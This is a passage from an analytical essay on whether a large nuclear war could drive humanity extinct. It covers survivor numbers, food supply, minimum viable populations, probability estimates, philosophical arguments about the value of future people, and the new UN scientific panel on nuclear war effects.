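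### What remains of eight billion people

Percentages of deaths make extinction look closer than it is. Death rates of 99% and 99.99% sound similar, but in a world of about 8 billion people, the first would leave about 80 million survivors and the second about 800,000.

| Share of people who die | Survivors | Roughly the population of |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | Europe |
| 99% | 80 million | Germany |
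| 99.9% | 8 million | Hong Kong |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Bhutan |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Andorra |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | a small town |

Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, assessed how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation after losses of this size. She thought extinction very unlikely with 800 million survivors, ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely with 800,000 survivors after a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons. She thought it would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

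To get from the famine studies' projections to that point, a second catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99% of the 1.4 billion people who still had food.

### Food for the survivors

The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson tested premise 5 on island nations. They took each nation's food energy production per person, reduced it by the loss Xia's group had calculated for each soot load, and kept the nations that still had at least 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. After 150 Tg of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu remained. Australia would have enough surplus food to feed tens of millions more people.

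These results depend on the same untested crop model as the famine totals, and on farms being able to switch crops and find fuel. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, New Zealand does not currently grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed all its people after a nuclear war. It could plant more, build greenhouses or keep livestock on hardy grasses. Even if it could not feed everyone, it may still feed most of its people, and premise 5 is true only if it feeds no one.

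Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that even an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation was unlikely, because New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape both the bombs and the worst of the cold. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* quotes the passage and disputes it. Boyd and Wilson dispute it in more detail, arguing that without foreign ships New Zealand would run short of diesel, tyre rubber, lubricating oil, electronics and spare parts, and might be reduced to an eighteenth-century farming society.

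Those are good objections to Ord's claim about civilisation, but they hardly weaken the case that the species would survive, since it did so with eighteenth-century technology. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands may matter more for human survival than New Zealand, because most of their people live in villages and already grow much of their own food.

The sea would provide food too. Boats now land about 80 million tonnes of wild marine fish a year. If half of that is edible and each edible gram provides one kilocalorie, the catch could meet all the energy needs of about 57 million people. After a 150 Tg war there would be somewhat fewer fish and much less fuel to catch them. Even a tenth of today's catch could keep more than 5 million people alive, most of them on coasts.

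Rodriguez's argument relies heavily on stored goods. She expects survivors to live for some years on what the dead have left behind, and to use this "grace period" to learn farming and fishing. She calculates that grain stocks could in theory feed 800,000 survivors for hundreds of years, so the real limit is how soon food spoils. This reasoning fits a sudden plague better than a nuclear winter, in which most victims would starve over a year or two and eat most of the stocks first. People still alive in the third year would mostly be those who already had a supply of food, and the others would have left them less than Rodriguez assumes.

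### How few people are enough

Small populations face two dangers. Relatives have children together, which brings out inherited diseases, and bad luck such as an epidemic or a run of failed harvests can finish a group that is too small to absorb the loss. For the first danger there is a simple formula. A population with *N* breeding adults keeps, on average, this share of its genetic variety after *t* generations:

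(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

With 50 breeding adults, a group loses about 10% of its variety in ten generations. With 500 it loses about 1%.

Rodriguez puts the minimum for a lasting population at between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report that as few as 300 might be enough. Oman used 1,000 to 5,000. Rodriguez cites the Ashkenazi Jews, some 10 million people descended from about 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. This is evidence only about genetics, because those 350 people lived among much larger populations.

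Isolated peoples are a better test, and some lasted much longer than others. A few thousand Tasmanians lived cut off from everyone else for about 10,000 years, until British settlers arrived. The Norse settlements in Greenland, with perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, disappeared in the fifteenth century after more than 400 years, as the climate cooled and trade with Norway dwindled, while the Inuit survived there. Rodriguez gives a similar example, the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped British sailors died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Skills can matter as much as numbers, although as many as 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers and already have some of the skills needed.

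Survivors might also be too scattered to find each other. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the Earth, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire. Rodriguez expects bands to meet at rivers, roads and ruined cities, and to signal with fires or radios. Fear of infection or attack might keep them apart for a few years, but she doubts that thousands of bands would all avoid each other for a generation.

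Her main reason for optimism is that many separate groups would all have to fail. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is *p*^*n*. Suppose that 8 million people survive and that every group, whatever its size, has a 99% chance of dying out:

| Groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
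|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez finds the last two rows implausible because she cannot believe that a group of 100,000 people would have a 99% chance of leaving nobody alive. The independence of the groups is harder to defend, as she acknowledges, since one nuclear winter would affect all of them. Suppose there is a probability *c* that some shared condition kills every group. The chance of extinction is then:

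*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

If *c* is 1%, the 1 in 3,000 in the first row becomes about 1 in 100, and splitting the survivors into more groups would not reduce it. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is that a single cause would kill all the groups, which cannot be worked out from the number of groups. Rodriguez says her work was preliminary. She spent about an hour on whether the survivors would be too spread out and about another hour on natural shocks such as drought.

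### Dying out later

Rodriguez deliberately left out two slower routes to extinction, a second catastrophe and centuries of economic stagnation. Premise 6 covers both.

A population of 1,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach 8 million in about 900 years. At 0.1% a year it would take about 9,000 years, and the world's population mostly grew more slowly than that before industrialisation. Survivors might therefore stay few, and vulnerable to bad luck, for a very long time.

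Survivors might also fail to rebuild industry. Miners and drillers have already taken much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach, so survivors would need other sources of heat and power. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, the science writer Lewis Dartnell discusses how they could recover without much coal or oil. Permanent failure would be a disaster for civilisation, but human beings lived without industry for about 300,000 years. If a species typically lasts between one and ten million years, its yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Ten thousand extra years without industry would then add at most about 1% to the risk of human extinction. The risk would be higher while the population was very small.

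Further wars could also lead to extinction. Both sides would probably keep some warheads in reserve, and a later attack on surviving cities would add more smoke. Sagan feared that if a first strike destroyed the high command, local officers might go on firing for weeks. Rodriguez doubts that anyone could hunt down small groups of survivors spread over several continents. She worries more that nearly all the survivors might crowd into one habitable region, such as part of Australia, and that one faction there might use the remaining weapons against another.

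A pandemic seems the most serious of the later threats, because a disease can spread from person to person to places that no missile would target. A commenter on the forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* suggested that a nuclear war might lead states to release biological weapons while destroying the defences against them. Martin thought in 1983 that biological warfare posed a greater threat of extinction than nuclear war. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation has more recently taken the same view, and he ranks pandemics in general above nuclear war, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

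With few ships or aircraft running, isolation would help against disease, but the places safest from one disaster may be vulnerable to the next. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, pandemics, large eruptions and other global catastrophes, and found no country that could withstand all of them. Australia came closest, but it would still need trade. An island that closed its ports to keep out a plague would also lose imports of fuel and medicine. Partly for such reasons, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, propose refuges underground or in space that could run without relying on the Earth's surface.

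### Multiplying the premises

The chance of a chain of events is the chance of the first event, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Premise, given the ones before it | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| 1. A large war happens this century | 20% |
| 2. It burns a great many cities | 20% |
| 3. The soot load reaches about 150 Tg | 25% |
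| 4. Severe conditions reach every region | 10% |
| 5 or 6. Nobody gets through, or everyone dies out later | 2% |

The last row combines two routes to extinction, so their chances add, for example 0.5% for famine and 1.5% for later extinction. Multiplying the five rows gives a chance of 1 in 50,000 for the century, which is tiny although none of the individual figures is. If the war has already happened, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

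Doubling every figure would also raise the result 32-fold, to about 1 in 1,600, and nobody knows these chances to within a factor of two. Ord's own estimate, in *The Precipice*, is a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, so the estimate includes an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), he said that the risk comes through nuclear winter. Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for *The Spectator*, was surprised that Ord thought it possible but unlikely that a nuclear winter would kill everyone. The commenter who worried about biological weapons thinks Ord's estimate for nuclear war is too high.

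### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The method works only if each figure is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true, which is easy to forget. A war in which both sides aim at cities would send up more soot, hit more countries and kill more of the people who know how to run farms and ports than a large war in general, so the later premises are more likely to be true after such a war.

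The premises also depend on the same unknown facts. If soot rises higher and lasts longer than the models predict, then the soot load, the cold in the south and the length of the famine will all be worse together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world is sturdy, so that each of four premises has a 10% chance of being true, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, so that each has a 70% chance. On average each premise has a 16% chance, and multiplying four of those gives about 1 in 1,500. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

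0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.024

That is about 1 in 40, nearly forty times higher. Almost all of this probability comes from the fragile world, so a good estimate depends mainly on how likely that world is.

Multiplying probabilities also covers only the routes to extinction that somebody has thought of. A careful scientist in 1981 would have left out smoke. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a large war sets off some unknown process that kills everyone, that chance alone is ten times the 1 in 10,000 from the table. Nobody can measure the chance of such a process, so Oman's 1 in 100,000 seems too precise, even if his reasoning about the known dangers is sound.

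To cause extinction, an unknown process would still have to kill people in Vanuatu as well as in Siberia, including those with stored food, warm clothes and shelter, and leave no group of a few hundred alive anywhere. Fallout, ozone loss and smoke all looked at first as though they might do this, but later research found ways people could survive each of them. That is some evidence that people could also survive an unknown process, though three cases are not many.

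## What an uncertain chance of extinction justifies

A chance of extinction may affect what governments should do even if nobody can measure that chance. Jonathan Schell, Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit each argued, for different reasons, that it matters enormously.

### Schell: no right to gamble

Schell accepted that a nuclear war might well leave survivors. His argument needs only the possibility that it would not:

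1. A large nuclear war might cause human extinction.
2. Extinction differs in kind from every other loss. Other defeats happen within human life, which goes on afterwards, but extinction ends all human purposes for good.
3. In human terms the loss is therefore infinite. A fraction of infinity is still infinity, so even a small chance of extinction is immeasurably worse than any ordinary risk.
4. Nobody has the right to gamble with such a loss. People must treat nuclear weapons "as though we knew for a certainty" that using them would end the species.

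The third step has implausible consequences. If every chance above zero is infinitely bad, a risk of one in three is no worse than one in a million, and lowering the risk without eliminating it achieves nothing. Schell's own account of disarmament shows the problem. He imagined a council with the power to do whatever would save humanity from nuclear weapons. It destroys all the warheads, but hostile countries could rebuild them within months. It then destroys the factories, the factories that built those factories, and finally the blueprints, but people could still work everything out again from basic physics. Some risk would always remain, so by this reasoning a world without nuclear weapons would be as bad as the world of 1982, which had some fifty thousand.

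The argument is more convincing without the claim that extinction would be an infinite loss. A few leaders risk the lives of everyone else, including people in countries outside the conflict, and the loss would be irreversible. That is a good reason to demand a very strong justification for even a small risk. But if the loss is not treated as infinite, the size of the risk matters again, and so does which policy carries the smaller risk.

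### Sagan: 500 trillion people

In his 1983 essay, Sagan rejected the view that killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million people. He also counted the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and a future for humanity of some ten million years, which he took as typical of a successful species. That makes 100,000 generations of about 5 billion people, or 500 trillion lives. Because a war might instead kill 500 million, he judged the stakes a million times greater for extinction.

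Luke Oman put the chance that the 150 Tg war would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying Sagan's 500 trillion future lives by those odds, which he did not do himself, gives an average loss of 5 billion to 50 billion lives. Even the lower figure is about the number of people Lili Xia's group expects to have no food after the same war.

The result depends on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last ten million years. If other dangers, such as pandemics, gave humanity a 1% chance of dying out in each century, it would last another 100 centuries on average, and the expected number of future people would fall to 500 billion. With Oman's odds, the expected loss would be 5 to 50 million lives, far fewer than the famine would kill. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest if humanity is otherwise safe, or can make itself safe.

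Others have put a much lower price on extinction. Rendall, who has written on the ethics of extinction, cites the American judge Richard Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, which Posner called very conservative. Multiplying the invented figures given earlier for the premises produced a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction by nuclear war this century. At Posner's price, removing that risk would be worth about $12 billion, roughly the cost of one American aircraft carrier. The action that a small chance of extinction justifies depends as much on the value placed on the future as on the size of the chance.

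Besides numbers of people, Sagan counted the loss of culture and science, and the loss of meaning in the lives of ancestors who had worked for their descendants.

### Parfit: 99% and 100%

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

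Parfit pointed out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything up to now would fill a fraction of a second. Extinction would prevent the rest of that history, but if a war left survivors, they and their descendants might still live through it.

Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would count the happiness of all later generations. Others see little value in a mere total and care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the highest achievements to lie in future centuries. More than thirty years later, Parfit (2017) added in *On What Matters* that if human beings are the only rational beings in the universe,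 it matters even more whether they have descendants.

The comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would recover. If they remained subsistence farmers for as long as the species lasted, the people who care most about science and art would think the two wars almost equally bad. Parfit also rejected classical utilitarianism, one of his two supporting views, because it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. He admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided this conclusion and also solved the related problems.

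### Whether the unborn can lose anything

If only deaths count, Parfit's ranking reverses. In a world of 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people causes about 7.9 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 80 million. Sagan's calculation and the utilitarian version of Parfit's argument therefore work only if the absence of future people counts as a loss.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends that claim with a case invented by Jonathan Glover. Everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives better but leaves them infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. McMahan thinks this outcome is worse than one in which people have children and live slightly less well. He concludes that people who could have had good lives must matter for their own sake, because they are the only ones who miss out.

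Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees that merely possible people matter, and even that they lose something by never existing, but denies that McMahan has shown that this loss counts morally. She proposes that a loss can count against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. Creating a miserable child therefore makes things worse, because the child exists and suffers, but a happy child's loss from never being born does not count, because the child never exists in that outcome. Roberts had no third child and sees no reason to think the world worse for it, however happy the child would have been.

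McMahan argues that if the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create someone, the prospect of a happy life should be a reason to do so. Roberts worries that McMahan's side of the debate could require people to accept much worse lives for the sake of human survival, if extinction is the worst of all outcomes. The philosopher Robert Adams, in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (1989), also argued against Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality.

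Nuclear war differs from Glover's pill because everyone alive would die by violence, hunger or disease. Under Roberts's rule, all those deaths would still count, and only the trillions of people who would never be born would be left out. A war that killed everyone would therefore be slightly worse than one that killed 99%, and still one of the worst things people could do.

### What extinction adds to billions of deaths

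The case for preventing nuclear war does not depend on how we value people not yet born. If 5 billion people would starve after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, a policy that cut the chance of that war by one percentage point would save 50 million lives on average.

The possibility of extinction matters more when people have to choose between precautions. Emergency foods could save billions of people after a war. A sealed refuge for a few thousand would save hardly anyone now alive, but it might preserve the species. Someone who accepts Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives could reasonably spend a great deal on the refuge, while someone who shares Roberts's view would spend nearly everything on food.

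### Opposite policies from the same danger

Even people who agree on the stakes can draw opposite conclusions from an uncertain risk. Sagan wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90%, to below the 500 to 2,000 warheads he thought could set off a climatic catastrophe. He also saw that his findings could support very different plans. Weapons designers could propose small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and so start few fires. He feared these would be ideal for a first strike. Supporters of missile defence could say that it had become more urgent. A government might even move its missile silos into cities and forests, so that any attack on them would ruin the attacker's climate too.

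Sagan argued that nuclear winter would make a large first strike suicidal even if the victim never fired back. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), describes a suggestion that this "self-assured destruction" has replaced mutual assured destruction. If fear of nuclear winter restrains leaders, cutting arsenals below the level that could cause it, as Sagan proposed, would remove the restraint. Sagan argued that about a thousand warheads would still deter an attack, as similar arsenals had in the 1950s and 1960s. He preferred a world in which nuclear winter could not happen, whatever leaders and machines did.

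Choosing between these positions requires an estimate of how each policy would change the chance of war. That estimate is at least as uncertain as the chance of extinction, and none of the three arguments includes one.

### The charge of advocacy

Politicians talked about extinction long before scientists studied the smoke from nuclear war. In 1956 President Eisenhower wrote that the human race must accept the end of the era of armaments "or die". Jimmy Carter spoke in his farewell address of "the survivors, if any", and a Soviet government booklet of 1981 said that nuclear war might destroy all mankind. Schell complained that leaders used the end of civilisation, of humanity and of all life more or less interchangeably. Scientists' calculations in 1983 gave the fear of extinction more authority.

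Critics accused the scientists who warned of nuclear winter of bending the science to serve disarmament. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog, quotes two such critics. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. Kerry Emanuel, a climatologist, wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity".

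Some of the evidence supports them, notably Sagan's early announcement of the results and his reliance on the doubtful threshold. The historian Simone Turchetti describes him as eagerly taking on the role of advocate. But Sagan published his policy argument under his own name, separately from the paper in *Science*. He also thanked Rathjens and Edward Teller, among others, for discussing the essay or reviewing a draft.

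Politics influenced which questions scientists asked. Martin traces the 1982 special issue of *Ambio* to the revival of the peace movement, which had spread among doctors, scientists and engineers. But Crutzen had expected to write about ozone, so the editors' interest in nuclear war cannot explain his finding about smoke. The American government also worried about Soviet political use of the theory, and its Defense Nuclear Agency paid for Goure's *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) to examine it.

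Advocacy cannot explain the predicted cooling itself, because groups with no stake in Sagan's campaign, including one at Los Alamos, found it too.

### The charge that institutions discouraged research

Turchetti (2021), in *Trading Global Catastrophes*, also found evidence of pressure from the other side in NATO's response to nuclear winter. The alliance had decided in 1979 to put new American missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks, and the prospect of a ruined climate made that policy harder to defend. NATO officials avoided commenting on the theory for some time and gradually removed the subject from the research and debates that the alliance sponsored.

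Turchetti (2022) reports in *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* that the physicist Robert Chabbal secretly blocked Crutzen's plan to bring nuclear winter into NATO's science programme. At seminars in Erice, Sicily, Teller and the Italian physicist Antonino Zichichi cast doubt on the predictions. The US Department of Defense then endorsed the seminars' conclusions and offered Reagan's missile defence programme as an answer to nuclear winter.

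This is good evidence about NATO, but NATO was only one source of money. In the same years, American weapons laboratories did some of the main modelling and SCOPE completed its large international study. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, Jehn says that the field lost part of its funding in the late 1980s and 1990s, citing Turchetti. Jehn also blames the general loss of interest after the Soviet Union broke up, and credits private donors with the later revival. Turchetti has shown that officials discouraged research in one organisation, which is far from showing that they suppressed the subject.

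A more recent concern is who funds the think tanks that advise governments. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2025) examined 45 of the world's leading foreign policy think tanks and found that all had accepted money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts, almost all of whom admitted to censoring themselves. One had resigned after a director cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. Egeland and Pelopidas thought direct censorship was rare, and that donors had more influence by choosing which people and questions to fund.

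The finding that all 45 took such money is less damning than it sounds, because the study counted every NATO member as a government with an interest in nuclear weapons. Even a grant from the Danish foreign ministry would count. The study did not cover donors who favour disarmament, and the researchers chose interviewees to find out how influence works, not to measure how common it is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative takes money from Canada and the Netherlands, both NATO members, and has still urged governments in its papers to give more attention to the global effects of nuclear war. Conflicts of interest may help explain why few institutes study nuclear winter, but they are not evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce.

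### Whether the warnings reduced the arsenals

Tegmark wrote that the alarm raised by American and Soviet scientists contributed to Ronald Reagan's and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to start reducing their arsenals. Some direct evidence supports this. Reagan told the *New York Times* in 1985 that reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war might have no winner, and recalled the year without a summer after a volcanic eruption. Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

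The timing also fits, though only loosely. The world's stock of warheads kept growing after the 1983 announcement until it peaked in 1986, then fell steeply. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. A leader's later account of his motives is weak evidence of how much each one mattered.

In *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, a 2023 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Malhotra and Jaworek conclude that the consequences of nuclear use have remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy for forty years. Both claims could be partly true, because the fear of nuclear winter may have strengthened two leaders' wish to negotiate without changing how their officials planned for war. The Future of Life Institute gave Alan Robock an award in 2022 for reducing the risk of nuclear war through his research, but Tegmark helped found the institute,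 so the award is not independent support for his claim.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations last made a broad study of the effects of nuclear war in 1988. Scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons suggested a new one, and Ireland and New Zealand put the idea to the General Assembly. In a committee vote on 1 November 2024, 144 countries, including China, voted in favour. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained.

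These details come from *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) by Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group that had lobbied for the study. The group says France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to persuade other NATO members to vote against the study. It also takes the opposition as proof that these governments know how devastating their weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out. The opposition doesn't prove this, because a government might oppose a study if it expects the authors to be biased.

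The UN General Assembly established the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, its 21 members serve in a personal capacity and cover seven areas, from nuclear physics and climate to medicine and economics. They are to examine the local, regional and planetary effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. The panel is chaired by Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, and its final report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

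The panel first met in September 2025 and chose Masao Tomonaga, an 82-year-old doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, as co-deputy chair. Jiji Press's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reported that he hoped to influence nuclear states by using science to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race".

The evidence does not support that statement. Even under the worst famine estimate, more than a billion people would still have food. Tomonaga announced a result two years before the report was due. Philip Handler made a similar mistake in 1975 when he promised that humanity would survive. Tomonaga is one of 21 members and was speaking to reporters, so his words do not bind the panel. But if its report made the same claim, governments that opposed the study would have an easy excuse to dismiss its findings on famine, which rest on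 much better evidence.

In April 2026 Pugwash, a scientists' group that works on disarmament, co-organised an event during a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to its account, *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026), Tomonaga spoke only about medical studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, including their cancers, depression and post-traumatic stress. Cetto said that scientific findings could help identify practical steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war.
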